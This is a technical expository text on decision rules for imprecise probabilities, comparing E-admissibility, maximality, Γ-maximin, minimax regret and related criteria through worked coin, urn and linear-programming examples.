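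Maximality can also be easier to compute, but this depends on the problem. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022), where the options are rankings and quickly become numerous, describes the E-admissible set as the harder one to compute. The difference can also be large if the credal set is not polyhedral and the agent has to replace it with a finite list of measures, because the extreme points are enough only for maximality. With eight states and a total error of at most 0.1 in the probabilities, the general upper bound in *Finite approximations to coherent choice* is roughly six billion measures. With a polyhedral set and a short menu, however, maximality may have no advantage. By Troffaes's count, finding the E-admissible acts among n takes n linear programs, while finding the maximal acts takes n² − n somewhat smaller ones. The six acts on the coin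 therefore require 6 programs for E-admissibility and 30 for maximality.

### Differences that pairwise comparisons miss

Suppose the agent knows that the coin came from one of two machines, so that p is either 0.28 or 0.70. Maximality depends only on the ends of the interval, so it still keeps acts 1, 2, 3 and 5. E-admissibility keeps act 3 for the interval but rejects it here, because act 2 is best at 0.28 and act 1 is best at 0.70.

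Rejecting act 3 is not obviously an improvement. Act 3 is worth 2.28 at one value of p and 2.70 at the other, while acts 1 and 2 could be worth as little as 1.12 and 1.20. The randomisation argument does not support the rejection either, because no mixture of the other acts is better than act 3 at both values of p. That argument needs a convex credal set. Levi required convexity, and polyhedral sets are always convex, but an agent that accepts non-convex sets has less reason to follow E-admissibility.

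Schervish and colleagues found a subtler case, with a credal set that is convex but not closed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of three states, and start with the triangle whose corners are (0, 0, 1), (1/3, 0, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3, 0). Along one edge, state 2 is exactly twice as probable as state 1. Remove the part of that edge where p₁ is at most 0.2, and keep everything else. The menu is:

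| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
| H | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − (2p₁ − p₂) |

Everywhere in the set, p₂ is at most 2p₁, so H is never better than F. They tie only on the remaining part of the edge, where p₁ is above 0.2 and G is therefore better than both. So H is not E-admissible.

But H is maximal, even if the menu includes every randomised act. F does not eliminate H, because the two tie on the remaining part of the edge. A mixture that gives G any chance does not eliminate H either. Close to the missing part of the edge, H is worth almost 0.2, while the mixture is worth less because p₁ is below 0.2. So if the credal set is not closed, the rules can disagree even when all mixtures are available.

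Adding back the single point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), where the missing part of the edge ended, makes H E-admissible, because all three acts are worth exactly 0.2 there. Maximality gives the same answer with or without the point. Schervish and colleagues show that this is true for every menu, so only E-admissibility can distinguish the two sets.

This matters little in practice. If H paid slightly less in state 2, it would not be E-admissible with either set, and if it paid slightly more, it would be E-admissible with both. A polyhedral set cannot have such an edge anyway. Even a strict linear constraint, such as "rain is more likely than snow", could not remove only part of an edge without also cutting into the triangle.

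The example matters more for what an agent's choices reveal about its beliefs, because someone who observed only the agent's pairwise preferences could not tell whether the extra point was in its credal set. Van Camp and Seidenfeld, in *Exposing Some Points of Interest About Non-Exposed Points of Desirability*, study when a set of probabilities can represent such preferences. The condition is "even convexity", which requires the set of gambles the agent strictly prefers to not gambling to be an intersection of open half-spaces. Several sets of probabilities may fit the same preferences, as the coin's interval and its two endpoints do, but there is always a unique largest one, which is convex.

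### How far apart may the supporting probabilities be?

Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. Like maximality, it allows a different measure to justify an act against each rival, but no two of these measures may differ by more than a tolerance ε. At ε = 0, the same measure must justify the act against every rival, which is E-admissibility. If ε is at least as large as the greatest distance between two members of the credal set, the restriction has no effect and the rule is maximality.

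In one example, a politician defending a policy may cite a different adviser against each alternative, and the tolerance limits how much those advisers may disagree.

Jansen and colleagues measure the distance between two probability measures by adding up the absolute differences in the probability of each state. With two states, this is twice the difference in p. Act C needs p to be at most 0.4 against A and at least 0.6 against B. These limits are 0.2 apart, so C is kept if ε is at least 0.4. Act 5 needs p to be at most 0.35 against act 3 and at least 0.4125 against act 2, so it is kept if ε is at least 0.125.

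An agent with no particular tolerance in mind can still use these thresholds to rank the maximal acts that are not E-admissible. Jansen and colleagues do this after adding a fourth act, D, to A, B and C. On the scale used here, D yields 6 in state 1 and 22/7 (about 3.14) in state 2. C and D have the same lower expectation, 4, and neither is E-admissible. D is at least as good as A when p is at most 0.44 and at least as good as B when p is at least 0.533, so a tolerance of about 0.19 is enough for D. C now needs a tolerance of 0.6, because it is as good as D only at p = 0.3 and as good as B only from p = 0.6. They suggest that this could be a reason to prefer D.

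The tolerance won't satisfy anyone persuaded by the randomisation argument, because every act it adds to the E-admissible ones is still worse than some mixture under every measure. It is more useful to an agent that accepts maximality but finds that it keeps too many acts.

### How much of the credal set supports an act?

The E-admissible acts may also differ in how much support they have. Jansen and Rodemann call the measures under which an act is best its *supporter set*. On the coin, the supporter sets are three intervals that together cover the whole range of p:

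| Act | Best when p is between | Length | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 and 0.40 | 0.120 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.40 and 0.667 | 0.267 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.667 and 0.70 | 0.033 | 8% |

Jansen and colleagues propose two ways to measure the size of a supporter set. The *maximal extent* is the greatest distance between two of its members. If distance means the largest difference in any one state's probability, the maximal extents on the coin are the lengths in the table. With three or more states, this measure can mislead, because a long, thin supporter set has a large maximal extent even though a small change in the probabilities may be enough to move outside the set.

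The *uniform extent* corrects for this. It is the largest amount by which the agent can raise or lower the probability of any one state, starting from some probability measure in the set, without leaving the set when the opposite change is spread equally over the other states. With two states it is half the length of the interval, so act 3 has 0.133, act 2 has 0.06 and act 1 has about 0.017. Act 3 ranks first on both measures.

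An agent should be careful about choosing act 3 for that reason. A larger supporter set is more probable only if the agent spreads its belief evenly over p, and a credal set is meant to avoid such assumptions. The ranking also depends on the scale. Measured in odds against heads instead of p, act 2's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.57 and act 3's from 0.5 to 1.5, so act 2 has slightly more support.

The length of the interval on which an act is best also depends on which other acts are available. Suppose we add an act that yields 3.01 on heads and 1.99 on tails, almost the same as act 3. The new act is better than act 3 whenever p is above 0.5, so act 3 is now best only between 0.4 and 0.5. This interval has length 0.10, which is shorter than act 2's, although the coin, act 2 and act 3 have not changed.

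## Can a credal set be made to yield a single best act?

In the coin example, E-admissibility leaves the agent with acts 1, 2 and 3, and maximality leaves act 5 as well. The agent can take only one of them, so it needs some further way to choose. Four well-known rules give each act a single score and choose the act with the best score:

- *Γ-maximin* chooses the act with the highest lower expectation. (Γ is a traditional symbol for the set of probability measures.)
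- *Γ-maximax* chooses the act with the highest upper expectation.
- The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, chooses the act with the highest value of αL(X) + (1 − α)U(X), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent fixes in advance.
- *Minimax regret* looks at how far an act's expected utility can fall short of the best available under the same measure, and chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.

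These rules always give an answer, apart from ties, but the evidence does not determine which of them to use.

### The four rules on the coin

The table gives each act's lower and upper expectations and its shortfall (its "regret") at the two ends of the range of p.

| Act | Lower | Upper | Shortfall at p = 0.28 | Shortfall at p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 0 | 1.60 |
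| 3 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 0.58 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.932 | 2.78 | 1.948 | 0.02 |

Γ-maximin picks act 5 and Γ-maximax picks act 2. Troffaes compares Γ-maximin to a game against nature, in which an opponent picks whichever measure in the credal set is worst for the agent.

Under the Hurwicz rule, act 2 scores 2.88 − 1.68α, act 3 scores 2.70 − 0.42α and act 5 scores 2.35. Act 2 has the highest score when α is below 1/7 (about 0.14), act 3 when α is between 1/7 and 5/6 (about 0.83), and act 5 when α is above 5/6. Act 1 never has the highest score, even though it is the best act whenever p is above 2/3, because its lower and upper expectations are both below those of act 2.

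With two states, setting α at one half amounts to maximising expected utility under a single prior. Each act's expected utility is a straight line in p, so the average of its lowest and highest values is its expected utility at the midpoint, p = 0.49. That prior is a neutral compromise only if the coin's bias is measured in probabilities, since the midpoint in odds corresponds to a different p.

Bradley mentions a variant that avoids fixing α by preferring one act to another only if the first scores higher for every α. In the coin example, this rejects acts 1, 4 and 6, but the agent still has to choose among the other three.

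Sources differ on which expectation α multiplies, so a value taken from the literature needs to be checked. Bradley puts α on the lower expectation, as we do here, but in 1951 Hurwicz put it on the best outcome, so that α = 0 was the pessimistic extreme. Jansen and Rodemann, who call the rule "Γ-maximix", use both conventions. Their worked example puts the weight on the lower expectation, but they also state that a weight of 0 gives Γ-maximin, which is true only if the weight is on the upper expectation.

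For minimax regret, the largest shortfall of an act X is

R(X) = max over π in M of [ max over Y of E_π(Y) − E_π(X) ].

With a polyhedral credal set, this maximum always occurs at a vertex. The best available expected utility is convex because it is the maximum of several linear functions, and it remains convex after we subtract the linear function E_π(X). A convex function on a polyhedron takes its largest value at a vertex. For the coin, we therefore need only the last two columns of the table. Act 5 falls short by at most 0.53 and act 3 by at most 0.60, so act 5 is the minimax regret choice.

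The rules can also lead to the same choice. In an exercise by Jansen and Rodemann, the agent knows only that each of four states is at least as probable as the next. The credal set has four vertices, which spread the probability evenly over the first one, two, three or four states. An act's expected utility at each vertex is therefore its average utility over those states.

| Act | Utilities in states 1 to 4 | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 | Vertex 4 |
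|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 2, 4, 6, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| R | 0, 9, 4, 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.33 | 4.25 |
| S | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 4, 3, 6, 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.33 | 4.5 |

Act T has the highest lower expectation, 3.5, and ties with R for the highest upper expectation, 4.5. Its largest shortfall is 1, at the second vertex, while every other act has a shortfall of at least 2 at some vertex. All four rules permit T, and the Hurwicz rule permits only T for any α above 0.

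### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence that people give extra weight to the worst case comes from Ellsberg's urn. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are black (blue in the version mentioned earlier) or yellow in an unknown proportion. A winning bet pays $100, which has utility 1, and a losing bet pays nothing, which has utility 0. The probability of black, b, lies between 0 and 2/3.

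| Bet on | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people choose red from the first two bets and black or yellow from the last two. No single prior fits both choices, because the first requires b to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. A different utility for money would not reconcile them, because every bet has the same prize.

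The lower expectation fits both choices, since 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3. Jansen and Rodemann credit this resolution to a 1998 paper by Kurt Weichselberger and Thomas Augustin.

The Hurwicz rule yields the same two choices as Γ-maximin whenever α is above one half, while Γ-maximax yields the opposite choices. Minimax regret yields a tie in each pair, because either bet could fall short of the other by as much as 1/3. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility permit both bets in each pair, so they allow the common pattern but do not explain why it is common. The common choices are therefore evidence that people are cautious about unknown probabilities, but they do not show that people consider only the worst case.

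Whether such choices are rational is a further question. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that they are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not want to conform to Savage's axioms, which require an agent to maximise expected utility under a single prior. In a passage that Jansen and Rodemann quote, Ellsberg reports trying the choices on prominent economists and statisticians. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, wanted to stand by their choices even after seeing the conflict with the axioms. The survey was informal, but it makes the pattern harder to dismiss as a mistake that people would correct on reflection.

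### The axioms behind Γ-maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, identified the preferences that amount to Γ-maximin. In their framework an act yields a lottery with known chances in each state, so the agent can mix any two acts. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state. Their axioms, in plain words, are:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
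2. The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a mixture of X with a constant act to the same mixture of Y with that constant act. This is *certainty-independence*.
3. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.
4. If X's result is at least as good as Y's in every state, then X is at least as good as Y.
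5. If X and Y are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. This is *uncertainty aversion*.
6. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in a theorem published in 1989, show that an agent satisfies the first five axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability measures, for some utility function. If the agent also satisfies the sixth axiom, only one such set fits its preferences. The hard part of the proof is constructing the set. For each act, Gilboa and Schmeidler find a probability measure under which that act's expected utility equals the value the agent places on it, and every other act's expected utility is at least the value the agent places on that other act. The credal set is the smallest closed, convex set that contains these measures.

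Certainty-independence replaces the independence axiom of standard expected utility theory, which allows the agent to mix in any act, constant or not. The urn shows why Γ-maximin needs the weaker version. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the agent gets its chosen bet or a bet on yellow. If it chose red, it now has a half chance of holding a winning bet if the ball is red or yellow, and the lower expectation is 1/6. If it chose black, it has a half chance of holding a winning bet if the ball is black or yellow, and the lower expectation is 1/3. An agent that follows Γ-maximin prefers red to black on their own, but it prefers black once yellow is in the mixture, because black and yellow together make up a known two thirds of the urn. Yellow acts as a hedge for black. A constant act cannot hedge anything, because mixing it in changes every lower expectation in the same way:

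L(λX + (1 − λ)c) = λL(X) + (1 − λ)c.

The first axiom matters just as much to how we interpret a credal set, because it rules out incomparability. In the coin example, an agent that uses Γ-maximin prefers act 2 to act 1 because its lower expectation is 1.20 rather than 1.12. If both payoffs of act 1 rise by 0.1, its lower expectation becomes 1.22 and the agent switches to act 1. The agent discussed earlier had the same credal set but could not rank the two acts, with or without this improvement. The axiom will seem natural to someone who thinks that a decision requires a ranking, but someone who adopts credal sets because evidence can leave acts incomparable has little reason to accept it.

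### Where the chosen acts stand

Γ-maximax always chooses E-admissible acts, while the acts Γ-maximin chooses are only guaranteed to be maximal. Troffaes proves both results, and the proofs are short if the credal set is closed.

Suppose X has the highest lower expectation on the menu, and take any rival Y. Because the set is closed, it contains a measure π under which Y's expected utility is as low as it gets. Then

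E_π(Y) = L(Y) ≤ L(X) ≤ E_π(X),

so Y is not better than X under π. There is such a measure for every rival, so X is maximal.

Now suppose X has the highest upper expectation, and let π be a measure under which X's expected utility is as high as it gets. For every rival Y,

E_π(Y) ≤ U(Y) ≤ U(X) = E_π(X).

Here π depends only on X, so the same measure supports X against every rival, which makes X E-admissible. In the first proof π depended on Y, so there may be no single measure that does this, as with Act 5.

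The Hurwicz rule and minimax regret also choose only maximal acts. If Y is better than X under every measure in a closed set, then Y's lower and upper expectations are both higher than X's and its maximum regret is smaller, so neither rule chooses X. Both can choose act 5, so neither guarantees E-admissibility.

### Objections to Γ-maximin

No probability in the credal set makes act 5 best. A defender of choosing it can reply that the agent wanted a guarantee, and act 5 guarantees 2.35, more than any other act on the menu. This reply is weaker if the agent can randomise, because mixing acts 2 and 3 guarantees 2.40.

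Γ-maximin also compares acts only by their worst case, the lower expectation. It therefore ignores that act 3 is worse than act 5 by at most 0.07 (when p is 0.28) but better by as much as 0.35 (when p is 0.70).

The problem is more serious when the credal set is very wide. Of the two bets discussed earlier on a coin of completely unknown bias, the first pays £1 for heads on the next toss, and the second pays £1 for ten heads in a row plus a penny in any case. Their lower expectations are zero and one penny, so, as Bradley notes, Γ-maximin chooses the second bet. Their upper expectations are £1 and £1.01, so Γ-maximax and every version of the Hurwicz rule also choose the second. Minimax regret does better here. It chooses the first bet, because in expectation the first never falls short of the second by more than a penny, while the second can fall short of the first by about 69 pence.

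Troffaes considers Γ-maximin appropriate if the agent is interested only in the most pessimistic solution. The credal set also limits the pessimism, since an agent that has restricted p to between 0.28 and 0.70 does not have to guard against p = 0. This partly defends Γ-maximin when the evidence is reasonably informative, but not in the ten-toss bet, where nothing has been ruled out.

A different complaint concerns new evidence. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, a narrower credal set can only remove acts from the choice. Troffaes points out that Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax lack this property, and minimax regret lacks it too:

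| Range of p | Γ-maximin | Γ-maximax | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.28 to 0.70 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.36 to 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| exactly 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the range narrows to between 0.36 and 0.60, act 3's lower expectation rises to 2.36 and it replaces act 5 as the Γ-maximin choice. This change is not a flaw in itself, because a rule that always selects one act must be able to change its selection for evidence to make a difference. But the agent loses a signal of how much it knows, since Γ-maximin gives a single act whether the agent is completely ignorant or certain of p. Under maximality, a long list of surviving acts is a sign that more evidence would be useful.

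Bradley also objects that Γ-maximin violates independence. Suppose an agent will roll a fair die and toss a coin of unknown bias. If the die lands even, the agent gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads. If it lands odd, the agent gets the payoff from whichever of two bets it has chosen. The first pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the second pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. If the agent considers only the odd branch, the bets' lower expectations are £0 and £2, so Γ-maximin chooses the second. If the agent evaluates the whole game before the roll, choosing the first bet gives an expected £5 on heads and £3 on tails, while choosing the second gives £1 and £7. The lower expectations are now £3 and £1, so Γ-maximin chooses the first.

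Bradley counts this against the rule, because the choice makes no difference if the die lands even. Gilboa and Schmeidler would reply that the agent is hedging. The even branch pays only on tails, so a bet that pays on heads protects the agent. Hedging seems a good reason before the roll, but that reason is gone once the die has landed odd. An agent that can change its mind may then abandon its plan, which causes trouble when choices come in sequence.

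### Levi's two-stage rule

Levi gives the worst case a smaller role. As Bradley describes the proposal, the agent first discards every act that is not E-admissible, then applies Γ-maximin to the rest as a test of security. In the coin example, acts 1, 2 and 3 remain after the first stage. Their lower expectations are 1.12, 1.20 and 2.28, so the agent chooses act 3. Its lower expectation is 0.07 less than that of act 5, but it is the best act for every p between 0.4 and 2/3.

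The drawback is that the choice between two acts can depend on a third act that the agent does not take. Minimax regret has the same drawback, and on the coin act 2 affects the two rules in opposite directions:

| Menu | Γ-maximin | Levi's rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts 3 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| acts 2, 3 and 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

On the smaller menu, Levi's rule picks act 5, which is E-admissible because it is better than act 3 when p is below 0.35, and which has the higher lower expectation. Adding act 2 makes act 5 no longer E-admissible. Under minimax regret, act 3 falls short of act 5 by at most 0.07 on the smaller menu, while act 5 can fall short of act 3 by 0.35. Adding act 2 raises the best expected utility at p = 0.28 from 2.35 to 2.88. The largest shortfalls become 0.60 for act 3 and 0.53 for act 5, reversing their ranking.

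Both rules violate what Bradley calls *contraction consistency*, which requires an act chosen from a menu to remain permissible when the agent loses some of the other options. Γ-maximin satisfies it, because an act's lower expectation does not depend on what else is on the menu.

How serious the violation is depends on whether the third act gives the agent a reason to reconsider. With minimax regret, it does if the agent cares about what it could have had. With Levi's rule, once act 2 is available, some act beats act 5 under every measure, though not always the same act. E-admissibility rejects act 5 for this same reason, so an agent that finds E-admissibility convincing should not be troubled by the switch.

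### Performing well across everything left open

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) defends rules of this kind for public policy. Manski argues that a planner who does not know the true state cannot maximise welfare, and can only look for a reasonable way to choose. A planner with a credible probability distribution over the states can maximise expected welfare. For a planner without one, Manski recommends criteria that work "uniformly well" over all the states left open, and discusses two, maximin and minimax regret. Manski's states include possible truths of scientific theories, such as the true success rate of a treatment, so an unknown probability can be part of a state. The two criteria then work in the same way as Γ-maximin and minimax regret on the coin.

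Manski's main illustration is a choice between two treatments. Suppose the evidence shows only that treatment A succeeds in 50–60% of patients and treatment B in 30–90%, and any combination of the two rates is possible. A planner using maximin picks A, because its lowest possible success rate is 50% and B's is 30%. A planner using minimax regret picks B, because B could fall short of A by at most 30 percentage points (30% against 60%), while A could fall short of B by up to 40 (50% against 90%).

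A planner who can divide the population does better still under minimax regret. When a fraction d of patients receive B, the largest shortfall is 40(1 − d) points if B is better and 30d points if A is. These are equal when d is 4/7, where the largest shortfall is about 17 points. Manski compares this division to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Maximin would still give everyone A.

Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio made a similar proposal for climate policy in 2021. There are many climate models, and nobody can show that one of them is best. Researchers usually average their projections. Manski and colleagues instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

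Manski's argument is convincing against planners who adopt one theory or one distribution merely to have something to maximise. But planners still need judgement, because the choice depends on the most extreme possibilities they leave open. If treatment B's highest possible success rate were 75% instead of 90%, A could fall short of B by at most 25 points, and a planner who had to give everyone the same treatment would switch to A. A planner who uses minimax regret therefore needs good reasons for the bounds, even if nobody thinks the extreme values are likely.

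### Leaving the answer indeterminate

All these rules assume that each act is either permissible or not. The philosopher Susanna Rinard rejects that assumption in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015). She is responding to Adam Elga and others, who claim that no plausible decision theory fits credal sets.

Rinard draws on *supervaluationism*, a theory of vague words. There are many reasonable ways to draw a sharp line between "bald" and "not bald". On this theory, someone is determinately bald if they count as bald on all of them, and it is indeterminate whether they are bald if the answer depends on the line. Rinard treats the measures in a credal set like these different lines. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every measure, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible under none. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the agent may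 choose it.

In the coin example, acts 4, 5 and 6 are determinately impermissible, because for every p in the range some other act is better. Acts 1, 2 and 3 are each best for some values of p but not for others, so their status is indeterminate. At least one of these three is permissible at every p in the range, so the agent determinately has a permissible option, but it is indeterminate which act that is. If new evidence restricted p to between 0.45 and 0.60, act 3 would be best throughout the range and so determinately permissible.

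E-admissibility separates the same three acts from the rest but permits all three. Rinard's theory is more cautious, which fits the idea that the evidence does not settle which act is best. However, it does not tell an agent which of the three to take. If the agent takes act 2, the theory implies that it is indeterminate whether the agent chose rationally.

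## Why do linear constraints make the comparison tractable?

A credal set usually contains infinitely many measures, and every rule described so far refers to all of them. A line graph is enough to compare acts across the whole set when there are two states, but with more states the agent needs a general method, which linear constraints provide. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so if one act is better than another at every corner of a polyhedral set, it is better everywhere in the set.

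### Two descriptions of the same set

An agent can describe a polyhedral credal set by its constraints or by its vertices. It can check whether a measure belongs to the set by checking that the measure satisfies every constraint. It can also generate members from the vertices, because the set consists of exactly their weighted averages.

With m states, we find vertices by turning m − 1 of the inequalities into equations. These equations, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, normally determine a single point, which is a vertex if it also satisfies the remaining constraints. For the tossed soup can, the six bounds give three pairs of parallel lines, which cross at 12 points. Six of these points violate another bound, and the other six are the corners of the hexagon.

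Now let v₁, …, v_T be the vertices, and let π be any measure in the set. Then π = w₁v₁ + … + w_Tv_T for some weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1, and

E_π(X) = w₁E_{v₁}(X) + … + w_TE_{v_T}(X).

Checking the six corners was enough for the soup can because a weighted average is never below the smallest number that goes into it. The same reasoning applies to the difference Y − X. If Y has a higher expected utility than X at each of the T vertices, it has a higher expected utility under every measure in the set, so we need only T comparisons instead of infinitely many.

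### Four ranked states

The exercise by Jansen and Rodemann with acts Q, R, S and T shows how this works. The agent's only judgement is that π₁ ≥ π₂ ≥ π₃ ≥ π₄, and the vertices are

v₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), v₂ = (½, ½, 0, 0), v₃ = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and v₄ = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

To see why, write d₁ = π₁ − π₂, d₂ = π₂ − π₃, d₃ = π₃ − π₄ and d₄ = π₄. The ranking holds exactly when none of these is negative, and

π = d₁(1, 0, 0, 0) + d₂(1, 1, 0, 0) + d₃(1, 1, 1, 0) + d₄(1, 1, 1, 1) = d₁v₁ + 2d₂v₂ + 3d₃v₃ + 4d₄v₄.

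The weights d₁, 2d₂, 3d₃ and 4d₄ sum to 1 because the probabilities do. For example, (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) is the average of the four vertices with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Act | Expected utility at v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄ | Lower | Upper | T minus this act at v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q = (2, 4, 6, 1) | 2, 3, 4, 3.25 | 2 | 4 | 2, 0.5, 0.33, 1.25 |
| R = (0, 9, 4, 4) | 0, 4.5, 4.33, 4.25 | 0 | 4.5 | 4, −1, 0, 0.25 |
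| S = (1, 1, 7, 7) | 1, 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 4 | 3, 2.5, 1.33, 0.5 |
| T = (4, 3, 6, 5) | 4, 3.5, 4.33, 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | – |

Interval dominance rejects nothing, because the highest lower expectation is 3.5 and every upper expectation is at least 4. Maximality rejects Q and S, because the last column shows that T is better than Q by at least 1/3 and better than S by at least 0.5 at every vertex. R and T remain, and both are also E-admissible, because T is best at v₁ and R is best at v₂.

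### The lower expectation as a price

An agent does not have to list the vertices to find a lower expectation. It can work directly from the constraints with a linear program, as the doctor did for the blood groups. An upper bound on a function f is also a lower bound on −f, so, as Troffaes notes, we can write every constraint as a lower bound, E_π(fᵢ) ≥ aᵢ. The program is to choose probabilities π(s) that minimise

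Σₛ π(s)X(s)

subject to Σₛ π(s)fᵢ(s) ≥ aᵢ for every i, Σₛ π(s) = 1 and π(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for such programs, moves from one vertex to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. It usually visits only a small fraction of the vertices. Other algorithms are guaranteed to finish in polynomial time in the size of the program.

Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*, which approaches the same number from the other side. Suppose we find a constant α and amounts λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

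α + Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(s) ≤ X(s) in every state s.

Taking expectations under any measure π in the credal set gives

E_π(X) ≥ α + Σᵢ λᵢE_π(fᵢ) ≥ α + Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ.

The right-hand side does not depend on π, so it is a lower bound on the lower expectation of X. The dual program maximizes this bound over α and λᵢ. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the maximum equals the lower expectation, provided the credal set is not empty.

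The dual has a natural meaning if we read lower expectations as buying prices, as Walley does. The agent has judged that each fᵢ is worth at least aᵢ, so a package of λᵢ units of each fᵢ plus a sure payment of α is worth at least α + Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ. If X pays at least as much as the package in every state, X must be worth at least that much. The lower expectation of X is the highest price the agent can justify this way from its own judgements. Walley calls this way of extending prices to new acts *natural extension*.

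Three acts from earlier illustrate this:

- Act 3 on the coin pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, which is the same as a sure 2 plus a bet that pays 1 on heads. The bet is worth at least 0.28, so act 3 is worth at least 2.28.
- Act 2 pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, which is the same as a sure 4 minus four such bets. Each bet is worth at most 0.70, so act 2 is worth at least 4 − 2.80 = 1.20.
- Act T pays at least as much in every state as a sure 3.5 plus half a bet that wins 1 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2. That package pays (4, 3, 3.5, 3.5). The agent thinks state 1 is at least as probable as state 2, so the bet is worth at least 0 and T is worth at least 3.5.

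The two programs together let a reader check the answer with a little arithmetic, without repeating the search. T's expected utility at v₂ is 3.5, so its lower expectation is at most 3.5, and the package shows that it is at least 3.5.

The amounts λᵢ also show which judgements affect an act's lower expectation. Act 2's package contains four bets priced at the upper bound on p. If new evidence lowers that bound from 0.70 to 0.69, act 2's lower expectation rises by 4 × 0.01, to 1.24. The package contains no bets priced at the lower bound, so raising that bound from 0.28 to 0.29 leaves act 2's lower expectation unchanged.

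### Contradictory judgements

Constraints can contradict one another even if each looks reasonable. Suppose tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or dry, and the agent judges that

- rain is more probable than snow by at least 0.1;
- snow is more probable than dry weather by at least 0.1;
- dry weather is at least as probable as rain.

Any two of these judgements are compatible, but no probability measure satisfies all three, so the credal set is empty. The linear program then has no solution, and a solver will report this.

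The dual shows what went wrong by treating each judgement as a commitment to buy a bet. The first bet wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it snows, and the agent will pay 0.1 for it. The second wins 1 if it snows and loses 1 if it is dry, also for 0.1. The third wins 1 if it is dry and loses 1 if it rains, at a price of 0. The payoffs cancel out whatever the weather, so the agent pays 0.2 and gets nothing back. Buying all three again raises the total price without changing the payoffs, so the "best price" for any act grows without limit.

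Troffaes states the general result that the credal set is empty exactly when the agent's prices lead to a sure loss of this kind. The losing package identifies a group of judgements that are inconsistent together, but not which one the agent should give up.

A milder fault is a bound that is looser than the agent's other judgements allow. In Quaeghebeur's example with three blood groups, A and B each have a probability between 1/8 and 3/8, and O has a probability between 1/8 and 7/8. These bounds are compatible, but A and B together have a probability of at most 6/8, so O must have at least 2/8. A and B together also have at least 2/8, so O has at most 6/8. The agent does not need to notice this in advance, because the linear program for O's lower probability returns 2/8 instead of the stated 1/8.

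### When listing the vertices helps

The ranking example has one vertex per state, and the same argument gives n vertices for n ranked states. Another convenient case is a set that Quaeghebeur calls "linear-vacuous". The agent starts from one measure p and mixes it with any measure whatever, giving weight 1 − ε to p and ε to the other. The set has one vertex per state, and the lower expectation is simply

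L(X) = (1 − ε)E_p(X) + ε × (the lowest utility of X).

With p = (¼, ¼, ½), ε = 1/3 and an act that pays (1, 0, −1), this is 2/3 × (−¼) + 1/3 × (−1) = −½.

Other credal sets have far too many vertices to list. If the agent gives a lower bound for the probability of every event (every set of states), the credal set can have as many as n! vertices with n states, which is 24 for four states and 3,628,800 for ten. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) report this bound in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* and credit it to work by Derks and Kuipers and by Wallner.

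The soup can's hexagon has 3! = 6 vertices, so it reaches this limit. Each vertex comes from one ordering of the three outcomes. We give the first outcome as much probability as the constraints allow, then the second as much as they still allow, and the third the rest. The order heads, side, tails gives (0.50, 0.35, 0.15), and the order heads, tails, side gives (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). This method works for many common kinds of lower probability, but not all.

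The limit of n! vertices applies only when the constraints are bounds on the probabilities of events. If the agent can also bound the expectations of other functions, a credal set over just three states can be a polygon with a hundred vertices, although the agent then needs about a hundred constraints to describe it.

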